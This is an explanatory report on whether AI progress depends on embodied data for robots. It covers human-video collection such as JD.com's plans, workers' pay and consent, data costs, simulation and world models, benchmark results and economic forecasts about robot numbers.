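*Being-H0.5* addresses the worry that every robot design would need its own data. Its developers trained a model on 16,000 hours of egocentric human video, 14,000 hours of data from 30 kinds of robot and 5,000 hours of general image and text data. They recorded each kind of movement, such as moving a wrist or closing a hand, in the same place in the data, whether a person or a robot made it. The model could then control five different robots. It sometimes succeeded at a task even when the training data had no examples of that robot doing it. But the training mixed so many sources that these results can't show how many robot hours the human video replaced.

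### JD.com's ten million hours

Other developers are planning much larger collections. *HumanNet* (2026) describes scaling up to a million hours of human video. In March 2026, the Chinese online retailer JD.com announced that it would collect 5 million hours of human video within a year and 10 million within two, along with a million hours of data from robots, according to the Hong Kong news service etnet (2026). That is about 1,140 robot-years of human video and 114 robot-years of robot data. JD.com said that more than 100,000 of its employees and up to 500,000 other people would take part.

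JD.com repeated the target in August, in *JD.com Unveils Robotics Strategy at World Robot Conference* (2026), and again in a November speech by Cao Peng, who chairs its technical committee. He still gave the deadline as within two years, according to Yicai Global's *China's JD.Com Puts Embodied AI at Core of Strategic Layout* (2026). If the two years now start in November, the deadline has slipped by about eight months. IT之家 reports that the company has recorded over 100,000 real tasks in more than 100 kinds of setting. Without a total in hours, outsiders can't tell whether it is on schedule.

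JD.com has the workplaces to collect data without robots, with more than 3,800 warehouses and over 50,000 cleaners who serve nearly 10 million households a year. Xinhua's *Glimpse of e-commerce giant JD.com's robot data collection center* (2026) shows technicians recording housework at a centre in Suqian, in eastern China, which has operated since October 2025. Suqian also has a "data collection neighborhood" where residents earn money by filming their chores, according to the technology news site Rest of World.

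The plan needs far fewer people than JD.com intends to recruit. Someone who records six hours a day for 250 days a year produces 3,000 hours in two years, so about 3,300 full-time recorders would be enough. If 600,000 people shared the target, each would record only 17 hours. A larger group costs more to organise, but its recordings would cover many more homes, tools and ways of working.

### Pay and consent

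Rest of World interviewed a mother in Shandong province who films herself doing chores for six hours a day at 20 yuan (about $3) an hour. At that rate, 10 million hours would cost 200 million yuan (about $30 million) in wages. That is 2% of the 10 billion yuan of resources JD.com has promised to put into robotics by 2028.

Studio work pays about as little and is harder. Hindustan Times' *China's new robot-training jobs pay up to $900 a month* describes a Beijing studio with a target of 160 recorded samples a day. A student doing similar work elsewhere earned 120 yuan for a day shift. Mint's *Workers in China are teaching robots everyday chores* adds that screens in the Beijing studio ranked workers by output and accuracy, and that many people in these jobs leave within weeks.

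Americans earn much more. Davis (2025), in *AI Companies Will Pay to Watch You Cook and Clean*, found a New York start-up offering up to $20 an hour for videos of household chores. Highly technical work, such as handling surgical equipment, could pay around $150. Rai reports in *China sends robots into the world to learn how to be human* that American companies buy recordings of workers in India and Vietnam, and the higher pay in America helps to explain why.

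Factory workers may find it hard to refuse to be filmed, unlike people who choose to film their own kitchens for money. DW's *India's workers train AI that may replace them* (2026) reports that thousands of Indian factory workers wear cameras on the job and that AI companies buy the footage. Many of the workers fear surveillance, losing their jobs and having little legal protection. A data supplier in southern China told Rest of World that some factory owners worry the equipment will slow their workers down.

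Cameras also film people who have no part in the agreement. In Suqian, staff at an elderly care home wear head-mounted cameras, which are likely to film the residents. JD.com promises to collect everything legally, but that leaves unclear how a resident with dementia would give consent.

### The cost of an hour

Equipment accounts for much of the difference in cost between teleoperation and human recording. *AoE* (2026) puts the equipment for one collector at over $50,000 for teleoperation, over $2,000 for headsets or motion-capture gloves and $300 to $800 for a handheld gripper. The table combines those prices with wages of $3 and $20 an hour, on the assumption that equipment lasts 2,500 recorded hours and that eight paid hours yield five recorded ones. Teleoperation needs two people per robot, as it did for λ0.

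| Method | Equipment per recorded hour | Total at $3 an hour | Total at $20 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperated robot | $20 | $30 | $84 |
| Headset or gloves | $0.80 | $6 | $33 |
| Handheld gripper | $0.10–0.30 | $5 | $32 |

These rough figures leave out checking, labelling and computation. They also count every hour as equally useful, an assumption λ0's developers tested on two tasks, closing a laptop and pulling a curtain. A human demonstration took 33 seconds of labour, compared with 141 seconds for a teleoperated one. But a robot trained on 200 human demonstrations scored 53.3%, while one trained on 50 teleoperated demonstrations scored 60.0%.

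The 200 human demonstrations took about 1.9 hours of labour and the 50 robot ones about 2.0. The two methods therefore did about equally well for the same amount of work, and the saving came from not needing a robot. For these two jobs, it took more than four human demonstrations to match one from a robot. Paxton's discount for human video had no measured ratio of this kind behind it. Fewer human demonstrations might be needed per robot one in pretraining, where the variety of homes and objects matters more.

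Robots that record while they work might eventually collect data more cheaply than people. At Todd's eventual price of $10,000, a robot that lasts three years and records five hours a day costs about $1.80 per recorded hour, and its owner buys it for other reasons. At $100,000, it costs about $18 per recorded hour. So the fleet becomes a cheap source of data only when robots are inexpensive and have plenty of work.

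### Simulation and world models

Simulation requires no paid operators or physical robots, and developers can run thousands of simulated robots at once. It has been most useful for teaching robots to walk. To simulate walking, a developer needs to know how the robot's feet meet the floor, as well as the robot's dimensions, weight and motor strength, which its maker can measure. The developer can vary the friction and weight at random during training so that the real robot's values fall within the range covered. The program can also detect falls without human help.

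Handling objects is harder to simulate because the developer has to model the objects as well. A kitchen contains thousands of them, and nobody has measured the stiffness of each sponge or the friction of each wet plate. A grip can hold or fail depending on a tiny patch of contact. Cloth, cables and liquids also change shape as the robot touches them. Errors in modeling all this are a large part of the sim-to-real gap. Ambi's early parcel sorters learned largely in simulation, but picking up a box with suction involves much simpler contact than using fingers.

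Newer methods, including several from 2026 that λ0's developers describe, try to build more realistic simulations out of recordings. LEGS places computer-generated demonstrations in front of photorealistic scans of real scenes. SUGAR takes interactions from human videos, corrects them to obey physics, and trains a humanoid on the result. GRAIL generates new interactions by combining 3D models of objects with what a system has learned from video. All three avoid teleoperation, but SUGAR and GRAIL still rely on video, so simulation may produce more training data from human recordings without replacing them.

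Testing policies in simulation can also save robot time. According to IT之家, JD.com claims that results in its own simulator agree with real tests about 90% of the time and that testing there is 3.2 times as efficient. It doesn't define agreement, though, and the results for λ0 and its competitors give some reason for caution.

| Model | Success in simulated tasks | Success in real tasks |
|---|---|---|
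| λ0 | 90.0% | 62.5% |
| StarVLA | 86.1% | 27.5% |
| Ψ0 | 85.6% | 10.0% |
| π0.5 | 51.1% | 40.0% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 48.9% | 7.5% |

The simulated and real tasks were different, and some simulated scores came from a public leaderboard, so these differences do not measure the sim-to-real gap itself. But the models' ranking changed considerably, with Ψ0 doing far better than π0.5 in simulation and far worse in reality. The simulated tests also underestimated the value of human data on real robots. Adding it raised λ0's success by about 11 percentage points in simulation and by 47.5 points on real robots.

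A learned world model replaces the simulator's hand-written physics with a network that predicts what will happen next, usually as video. Tesla, for example, has a network that generates what a car's cameras would see. Such a model can learn how cloth folds without anyone writing down the equations, and a robot can use it to compare possible movements before making one. But a model trained on video has no direct information about force. Small mistakes also build up, because each predicted image becomes the starting point for the next.

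The results so far are mixed. DreamZero, which uses a world model to control the robot, succeeded in 65.6% of the simulated tasks in the λ0 comparison. It did better than π0.5 but worse than ACT, which succeeded in 82.8%. ACT is the much simpler method that Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2023 with their pair of low-cost arms.

### Goldberg's objections

In his 2025 interview with The Robot Report, Goldberg objected to each of the usual shortcuts. Video is flat, so it does not show exactly how a hand moves in three dimensions. Simulation works well for running and acrobatics but not for dexterous work. Teleoperation produces only one hour of data for each hour of work.

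The objection to video is now much weaker. Zheng and colleagues recovered three-dimensional hand movements from ordinary cameras, and although the estimates were noisy, adding more of them kept improving the robot's performance. Video is still less suitable for tasks that need precise contact, because it doesn't record force and because an error too small to matter when reaching for a cup can ruin the insertion of a peg. His objection to simulation largely stands. The strongest results for handling objects, from GEN-1, EgoScale and λ0, all relied on recordings of real hands, followed by some data from real robots.

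Human recording produces no more data per hour than teleoperation, but there are far more people than robots. If JD.com's 600,000 recruits each recorded six hours a day for 250 days, they would produce 900 million hours in a year, slightly more than Goldberg's 877 million. Their wages would total about $2.7 billion at the Chinese rate, while a million robots would cost $10 billion even at $10,000 each.

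That comparison counts every hour as useful, but people repeat themselves as much as robots do. The mother in Shandong told Rest of World that her flat is now spotless because she cleans it every day for the camera. If only 10% of the hours were useful, the same 600,000 people would need almost ten years. Alan Fern, a roboticist at Oregon State University, told Rest of World that the approach is "very unproven", because nobody has shown that human video and teleoperation can produce a robot that works in any environment.

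Even if it works, developers will need some robots to connect what people do to what a robot's body can do. GEN-1 needed about an hour of robot data per task. At that rate, 10,000 tasks would take 10,000 robot-hours, which six robots could record in a year at five hours a day. Goldberg's target implies 7.3 million tasks at 120 hours each. At one robot-hour per task, about 4,000 robots could cover those in a year. These estimates assume that one hour is enough for jobs much harder than folding boxes, which Generalist AI has not shown.

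## Does general AI have to wait for data from bodies?

Even if people wear the cameras, collecting hundreds of millions of hours of physical experience could take years and cost billions of dollars. Whether the rest of AI has to wait for this data depends on which of three claims is true. The strongest is that AI can't reason or do research as well as people until it has learned from a body. A narrower claim is that robots need embodied data to do skilled physical work. The third is that, however clever AI becomes, it can't transform the economy until robots have the data to do manual jobs.

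### Reasoning without a body

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist for many years, supports the boldest claim with some arithmetic. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. The optic nerves have about two million fibres, and if each carries one byte a second, the child has taken in:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million bytes a second = about 115 trillion bytes

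A large language model trains on about 30 trillion tokens of three bytes each, or 90 trillion bytes, which a person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read. So the child has seen more data than the model has read, and nearly all of the child's data is about the physical world. LeCun concludes that text leaves out most of what people know. *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (Alliancy, September 2026) quotes him still calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

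The comparison depends heavily on how much data each fibre is assumed to carry. In a 2024 version, LeCun assumed ten bytes a second and a smaller body of text, and found that the child took in about 50 times as much data as the text contained. Bytes of vision are also a poor measure of what reasoning needs, since people blind from birth take in almost nothing through the optic nerve and reason as well as anyone. This doesn't show that a mind can do without a body, because they still learn through touch, hearing and movement.

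Even if LeCun is right, his numbers are a weak argument for building a large fleet. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. Zheng and colleagues used 20,854 hours of human video, and GEN-1 trained on about 31 times the child's total. Four robots recording 12 hours a day would collect 16,000 hours within a year. If AI still lacks what a child has, the likelier reason is that it learns less from each hour. LeCun seems to agree, since he proposes a different kind of model that learns to predict what will happen in video.

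Generalist AI makes a similar claim in its announcement of GEN-1. It argues that chatbots need a person to nudge them because they lack the intuition that comes from acting in the real world, where actions have consequences. It believes a machine can make sense of the knowledge on Wikipedia "only through experiencing the physical world". But the company tested GEN-1 on tasks involving boxes, phones and T-shirts, not on whether it understands an encyclopedia better than a chatbot does. The base model also got its physical experience from people wearing devices, so even if the claim is true, the experience doesn't necessarily have to come from robots.

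According to the roboticist Rodney Brooks in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Alan Turing wrote in 1948 that the sure way to make an intelligent machine was to replace every part of a person with machinery and let the result roam the countryside. Turing decided that this was too hard with the technology he had. Brooks expected language systems to need some grounding in the world. He now concedes that language models work much better than anything before them, with no direct experience of anything except language, and his doubts about robot learning are about manual dexterity.

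### What AI has done without robot fleets

The results of the past year or so make the boldest claim hard to defend for mathematics and software.

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) |
| METR's time horizon | 3.6 hours (GPT-5, released August 2025) | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, tested March 2026) |

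FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% and then solved the last problem no AI had solved. The two scores are from slightly different tests. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) has 43 problems, down from 50, after a review fixed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

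ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into unfamiliar game-like environments, all of which people can solve, and leaves it to work out the rules. The ARC Prize Foundation gives the starting score in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) and the later score in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). Astra scored 62.7% with the software the foundation uses to compare all models. It scored 99.9% on the same day with features OpenAI designed for managing the model's context. The foundation stresses that it is not claiming Astra is a general AI.

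METR's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The GPT-5 figure comes from *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), and a later METR correction lowered recent models' results by up to 20%. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

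The developers of these models don't publish their training data, which may include a good deal of video that people filmed. None of them is known to have used a large robot fleet, and it would be surprising if one had, because manufacturers shipped only about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. The models may well depend on the physical experience of the people who wrote the text, as a defender of the boldest claim could argue. But that experience would already be in the text, so nobody would have to wait for robots to collect it.

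The tests all take place on a screen, so they don't measure whether the same models could run a chemistry bench. They also cover only part of research. A mathematics problem in a benchmark has an answer that somebody can check, while a researcher has to decide which problems are worth years of work. An AI that has read about laboratories but never worked in one might propose experiments that no technician could carry out, although it could ask the technician what is feasible. Even if it needs someone to do an experiment, it doesn't follow that it needs millions of hours of robot recordings before designing one.

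### What text and pictures teach a robot

Skilled physical work is different, though robots don't start from nothing there either. A model can learn from text and pictures what a colander looks like, that pasta has to boil before it is drained, and that a full pan is heavy and hot. A robot with that knowledge can follow a new instruction and plan the steps in a sensible order.

A recipe's instruction to knead dough until it is elastic doesn't specify how hard to press, or how quickly to ease off as the dough starts to tear. Video adds the timing of visible movements, but not the force behind them.

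In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much the web knowledge helps. They took models that had already learned from images and text, added a small part that outputs movements, and trained each whole model on robot recordings. Then they trained the same designs on the same recordings again, starting from random numbers.

In one test, Calvin, a simulated arm attempts five tasks in a row in a scene whose colours differ from those in training. The score is the average number it completes. In the other, SimplerEnv, a policy learns from recordings of a real arm and is then tested in simulation on picking up a carrot, an eggplant and a spoon and on stacking cubes.

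| Model | Calvin, pretrained | Calvin, from scratch | SimplerEnv, pretrained | SimplerEnv, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, smaller version | 3.86 | 1.38 | 48.0% | 15.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, larger version | 4.06 | 1.77 | 46.8% | 18.2% |
| PaliGemma | 3.51 | 1.13 | 55.3% | 14.5% |

Without the web pretraining, the policies succeeded about a quarter to two-fifths as often on SimplerEnv. Other groups also found that pretraining helped. In *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization* (2026), policies trained from scratch did more than 20% worse on every benchmark. In *StarVLA-α* (2026), a model that started from random weights did substantially worse on every benchmark.

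Zhang and colleagues then looked for what the pretraining lacks. When they froze the part of the model that processes images, so that robot training couldn't change it, PaliGemma's success rate on SimplerEnv fell from 55% to 13%. Freezing the part that represents words made almost no difference. This suggests that the models already knew enough about words, but that their vision had to change before it could guide an arm.

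The models might have struggled because they had learned from photographs and now had to handle simulated pictures. To check, Zhang and colleagues gave another model extra training in predicting the movements in recordings of a real arm, then froze its vision part and trained the policy as before. Success rose from 27.6% to 45.7% when the vision part could learn during the extra training, but only to 28.0% when it was frozen then too. Learning from real movements therefore closed much of the gap that photographs had left, even though the vision part never learned from simulated pictures. This is good evidence that pictures and captions teach a model to recognise a spoon without teaching it the details that matter for gripping one.

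Training on more questions and answers about physical things didn't help either. Zhang and colleagues trained models to point at places in a picture, judge distances and answer questions about robot recordings. Training on one set of questions raised the model's score on that set's own test by 60% but slightly lowered its score on Calvin. *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization* is more encouraging. Its best policy first learned to locate objects and understand first-person views, then trained on robot data with a method that adjusts relatively few of the model's parameters.

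Zhang and colleagues tested only in simulation and didn't measure how many hours of robot data the pretraining replaced. The gain might also shrink as more robot data becomes available. Generalist AI says it trained GEN-1 from scratch on its half a million hours of physical recordings, which suggests that enough of this data can partly replace web pretraining.

### What hands have to feel

Brooks thinks even very large collections of data will not be enough, because they leave out touch. He has built humanoids since 1992 and says it is "pure fantasy thinking" to believe they will take over manual work within decades. He also co-founded a company that sells wheeled warehouse robots, and investors have asked him why it bothers with them when humanoids are coming.

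His argument starts with three successes of learning from raw data: recognising speech, labelling images and generating language. In each case, he argues, engineers first prepared the data in a way that suited the human senses. Before a speech system learns from a microphone's signal, for instance, software cuts the sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and splits each one into bands of frequencies. The techniques come from decades of work on telephone calls, which established which parts of the signal a listener needs. Clara Collier, who moderated the discussion between Cotra and Lee, summarises Brooks's view as being that robotics doesn't yet have the sensors to record the signals that guide a human hand, or a tested way of preparing those signals.

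He also quotes his colleague Benjie Holson on the problems with most demonstrations today. A teleoperator can't feel the forces at the robot's wrists or anything its fingers touch, and can't control the fingers much beyond opening and closing them. Holson guesses from videos that the robots are precise to within 1 to 3 centimetres. These limits don't matter much for folding towels, but they would for two of the challenges Holson has set for humanoids, hanging up a dress shirt that has one sleeve inside out and cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand.

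Generalist AI partly agrees. It says teleoperation produces slow, jerky data because of the lack of force feedback, along with delays and poor visibility, so it has people use their own hands instead. GEN-1's results are evidence against Brooks's pessimism, but folding boxes and packing phones are easier than the peanut butter job, and the company doesn't claim to have mastered jobs like that one.

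A robot might also not need a human sense of touch. Collier mentions the reply that robot hands could combine pressure sensors with infrared, much as driverless cars use laser scanners and radar to make up for having worse vision than people. Somebody would still have to record what those sensors measure while a hand works, so better sensors would change the kind of embodied data that robots need and might make existing recordings less useful.

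Skilled physical work therefore does seem to need embodied data when it involves varied handwork. But conventional engineering already handles exact, repetitive jobs without any training data, and people can supply most of the recordings for at least some of the other jobs.

### Two hurdles out of ten

If robots need this data and reasoning doesn't, AI could become very capable without automating most of the world's work. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) makes a similar argument. It defines transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks for $25 an hour or less, including the cost of any robot body. It lists ten things that have to happen by 2043 and estimates the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

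| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enough | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% |
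| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Depressions don't derail it | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. Learning and robots are separate entries because solving one problem doesn't solve the other. A factory can build millions of robots that haven't been trained to do anything, and an AI that has mastered every trade still needs a body to do the physical work.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders worry that much of learning has to happen in order. A chef improves by baking a soufflé, seeing what went wrong and baking another. An AI chef could bake a hundred at once, but all of them would follow the same bad recipe. People take 20 to 30 years to reach the top of a skilled profession this way, so an AI that appeared shortly before 2043 and learned like a person might not be ready until the 2070s. One possible solution they suggest is to put cameras and sensors on people as they work. In 2023 they weren't sure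 people would agree to this. Companies now pay people to do it, which is a reason to put the chance that AI can learn faster than people above their estimate of 40%.

Their estimate for robots starts with how much work the robots would have to do. If AI did the work of 500 million people at 2,000 hours a year, and 80% of it needed a body, the robots would work 800 billion hours a year. A robot that lasts 20,000 hours would then have to cost no more than $200,000 to keep the body's share of the bill to $10 an hour. The number of robots follows directly:

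800 billion hours a year ÷ 20,000 hours per robot = 40 million robots a year

That happens to be what half the world's car factories could build, judging by floor space. The same 800 billion hours would keep about 91 million robots working around the clock for a year, so doing 8% of the world's paid work would take roughly 100 million robots. Most of the data-collection targets require far fewer.

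In the paper's forum discussion, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objected that people learn to operate an unfamiliar machine within tens of hours by drawing on what they already know. An AI could draw on much more, he argued, and could run as tens of thousands of copies. Based on existing reinforcement learning, he estimated that a skill might take about 10,000 rounds of practice in sequence, with many attempts in parallel in each round. For an hour-long task, that comes to a little over a year.

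In that thread, titled *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, one of the paper's two authors agreed with nearly all of this but thought contact with the real world would still slow progress. A program can play millions of games of Go overnight because a computer can simulate the board and work out who won. Driverless cars have no such shortcut, and in 2023 they were still learning more slowly than teenagers. He said he was open to a figure higher than 40%.

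The driving example has weakened since then. Christiano gave about an 80% chance that cars would drive as well as people within ten years, and Waymo now carries paying passengers without drivers. Waymo's system needed many more miles of practice than a teenager does, so the point about slow learning stands, but the company still built a useful product.

Christiano also objects to multiplying the ten figures at all. The chance that five dice have an above-average total is about a half, because a high roll can make up for a low one. Requiring every die to be above average would put the chance at only 1 in 32. Similarly, very good algorithms could make up for expensive chips or clumsy robots. The reply was that each of the ten probabilities already assumes success at the earlier steps. That doesn't fully meet the objection, since a war or a shortage of chips would usually delay AI rather than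 make it impossible. The total of 0.4% is therefore probably much too low, but learning and robots can still be separate hurdles even if the figures shouldn't be multiplied.

### Directing people first

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubt that AI without robots would change much. They write that about 90% of workers earn less than $25 an hour, so an AI that cost that much and ran in a data centre would replace only well-paid jobs done entirely on computers. This conclusion depends on the price. At $1 an hour, the same AI could also take over lower-paid office work, and people would use it for tasks that no employee was ever paid to do.

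It could also take charge of the people who do physical work. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which the research organisation presents as a rough note, expects this to be the first of several stages. Office work is easier to automate, partly because companies have so many records of how people do it, while data on physical tasks is expensive to collect. Once AI can do the office work, it could watch manual workers through cameras and microphones and advise each of them as they go. Forethought estimates the effect on physical output:

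| Source of the gain | Increase |
|---|---|
| Each worker becomes more productive | About 2 times |
| Firms are better run | About 3 times |
| Office workers move to manual jobs | About 2 times |
| Total | About 10 times |

The total looks high. Top firms are three times as productive as the average partly because they have better machines, which good advice doesn't supply. Ten times the output would also take far more steel, electricity and floor space, however well people worked. But even doubling output would change the economy enormously, and it would require no robot data.

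Such a system would produce that data as a by-product. If 10 million workers wore cameras for five hours a day, 250 days a year, they would record 12.5 billion hours a year, about 14 times Goldberg's target. Much of the footage would be repetitive, and it wouldn't include force measurements. Many workers would also refuse to work this way. In his discussion with Cotra, Lee agrees that an AI could in theory run a whole society through people with cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could do everything at a reasonable cost, but he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

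After that, Forethought expects robots to take over physical work and build more robots. It makes two rough estimates of how fast they could multiply. The first is for American manufacturers, which own about $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings and add about $2.6 trillion of value a year. They could in principle reproduce their equipment in about two years, and better management by AI might cut that by half or more. The second is for a single humanoid. If it costs $100,000 and does work worth $240,000 a year, it pays for itself in five months. Forethought lengthens this to about a year because the factories also have to be built and building quickly costs more.

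Lee's view that 10 to 20 years of manufacturing remain after a working prototype is not far from the estimate above, though it sounds much slower. Going from the 54,000 humanoids of September 2026 to 100 million takes about 11 doublings, or 11 years at one doubling a year. Forethought also expects robots to get easier to make as their numbers grow. If the doubling time halved after every three doublings, Forethought's figure for the whole economy, the 11 doublings would take only five and a half years. Most of the disagreement is about whether that acceleration happens and when to start counting the years.

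Cotra and Lee give very different forecasts for when AI could keep itself running if every person disappeared. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median is 50 years. One of his reasons concerns semiconductor know-how, which a robot fleet wouldn't pick up by handling cups and towels. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much of the know-how is in the heads of people who look after one particular machine. Cotra replies that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on those jobs, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest from the textbooks and by trial and error.

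So the economic claim is true only in its strictest form. AI can't do nearly all jobs until robots can do the physical ones, but it could change the economy a great deal before then.

### If embodied data were free tomorrow

To test whether data from bodies is the binding constraint, suppose developers had as much of it as anyone could want. Tomorrow, each would receive 877 million hours of varied recordings, including forces and touch, in a form that suited any robot.

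| Goal | What would speed up | What would still hold it back |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and research | Perhaps work that depends on physical intuition | Computation, reliability on long tasks, the pace of real experiments |
| Skilled physical work | Learning to handle unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar places | Computation at first, then hands, wear and rare failures |
| Transforming the economy | Demand for robots | Gears, factories, repairs and permission to operate |

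Mathematicians and programmers would notice little difference, because AI has improved very quickly in their fields without the recordings. The recordings would also have no obvious use in training a model to prove theorems.

Robotics laboratories would notice a difference as soon as they had enough computers to process the recordings. The next problem would be the robots' hands. Brooks points out that hardly any industrial robots have jointed fingers, because nobody has made any strong and durable enough for the work. Most still use two parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the 1960s.

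Teleoperation offers a fairly simple way to tell whether a robot's hands or its training is at fault in a given job. If a skilled teleoperator can do the job through the robot, the body is good enough and the policy needs improving. If nobody can, more recordings of people doing the job with their own hands won't help that robot. Cotra wants to know whether engineers could already build an excellent hand for $100 million. If they could, the problem would be cost, which usually falls with mass production. Lee thinks cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks if people redesigned equipment for them, for example with bigger knobs.

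The number of robots would almost immediately become the limit on the economic effect. If all 54,000 humanoids worked around the clock without breaking down, they would work as many hours as about 240,000 full-time employees, in a world with roughly 5 billion workers. Factory arms and wheeled robots could use the data too, and would probably gain more from it than humanoids at first. Buyers would then want huge numbers of humanoids, and manufacturers would soon run short of reducers.

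Regulators and customers would also slow adoption. Lee compares the situation to Waymo's, which has working cars but still needs years to build enough of them and get approval in each place. He adds that even a very good robot can leave a person with the awkward 1% of the job, such as connecting cables in a crawl space. He thinks these remaining tasks would keep tens of millions of people at work because they are scattered across so many sites.

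Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's own figures support this. If free data made fast learning certain rather than 40% likely, their overall probability would rise from 0.4% to 1.0%. Making cheap robots certain as well would raise it to 1.7%. Making cheap computation alone certain would raise it from 0.4% to 2.5%. The totals are doubtful, but they show that even two people who took robots very seriously in 2023 saw computation as the larger obstacle.

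In the opposite case, with a hundred million free robots and no training data, the robots would gather even the highest target in days or months, if they found enough different things to do. A shortage of data is therefore easier to fix than a shortage of robots, since robots can produce data but not vice versa.

### How better AI could reduce the need for data

All of this assumes that the amount of data needed is fixed, but AI that is good at research could reduce it. Christiano thinks this is the most likely outcome. People become capable researchers after about 20 years of experience, and an AI running at ten times human speed could get the same amount in two, without touching anything. It could then reduce the number of robot-hours needed by finding learning methods that need fewer demonstrations, building better simulators, or working out hand movements from existing video.

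Even the author who replied to him on the forum describes such a route. He finds it hard to imagine an AI learning by trial and error on children how to teach them to swim. But he says it could use trial and error to become excellent at AI research, then at many other tasks, and carry over enough understanding to teach the children without any drowning.

More capable AI might also need less capable bodies. Christiano argues that a sufficiently powerful AI could transform the economy with existing robots. In his view, an AI of about human ability would need humanlike bodies but could justify spending millions of dollars on each, and a weak AI would need bodies far better than ours. His first case is little help in forecasting the next few years, because by "powerful" he means well beyond human level.

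The evidence that better models already need less robot data is mixed. Generalist AI found that GEN-1 matched GEN-0 in some tests with a tenth of the data for the task, but GEN-1 was trained on physical recordings. *StarVLA-α* compared models trained on text and pictures as starting points for robot control, and the strongest model also controlled robots best overall. Zhang and colleagues compared nine such models and found a correlation of 0.84 between general ability and robot control on the Calvin benchmark. The correlation was slightly negative on their other two benchmarks, and the smallest model came first on SimplerEnv. So a chatbot that gets better at answering questions about pictures isn't necessarily a better starting point for a robot.

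Some facts, such as how slippery a particular wet plate is, also have to be measured because reasoning alone can't reveal them. Forethought expects some technologies to speed up only after physical production does, because scientists need equipment for their experiments. A capable AI could choose those experiments well and learn more from each one. It might then need thousands of robots working on carefully chosen problems, while a less capable AI would need millions doing whatever their owners wanted.
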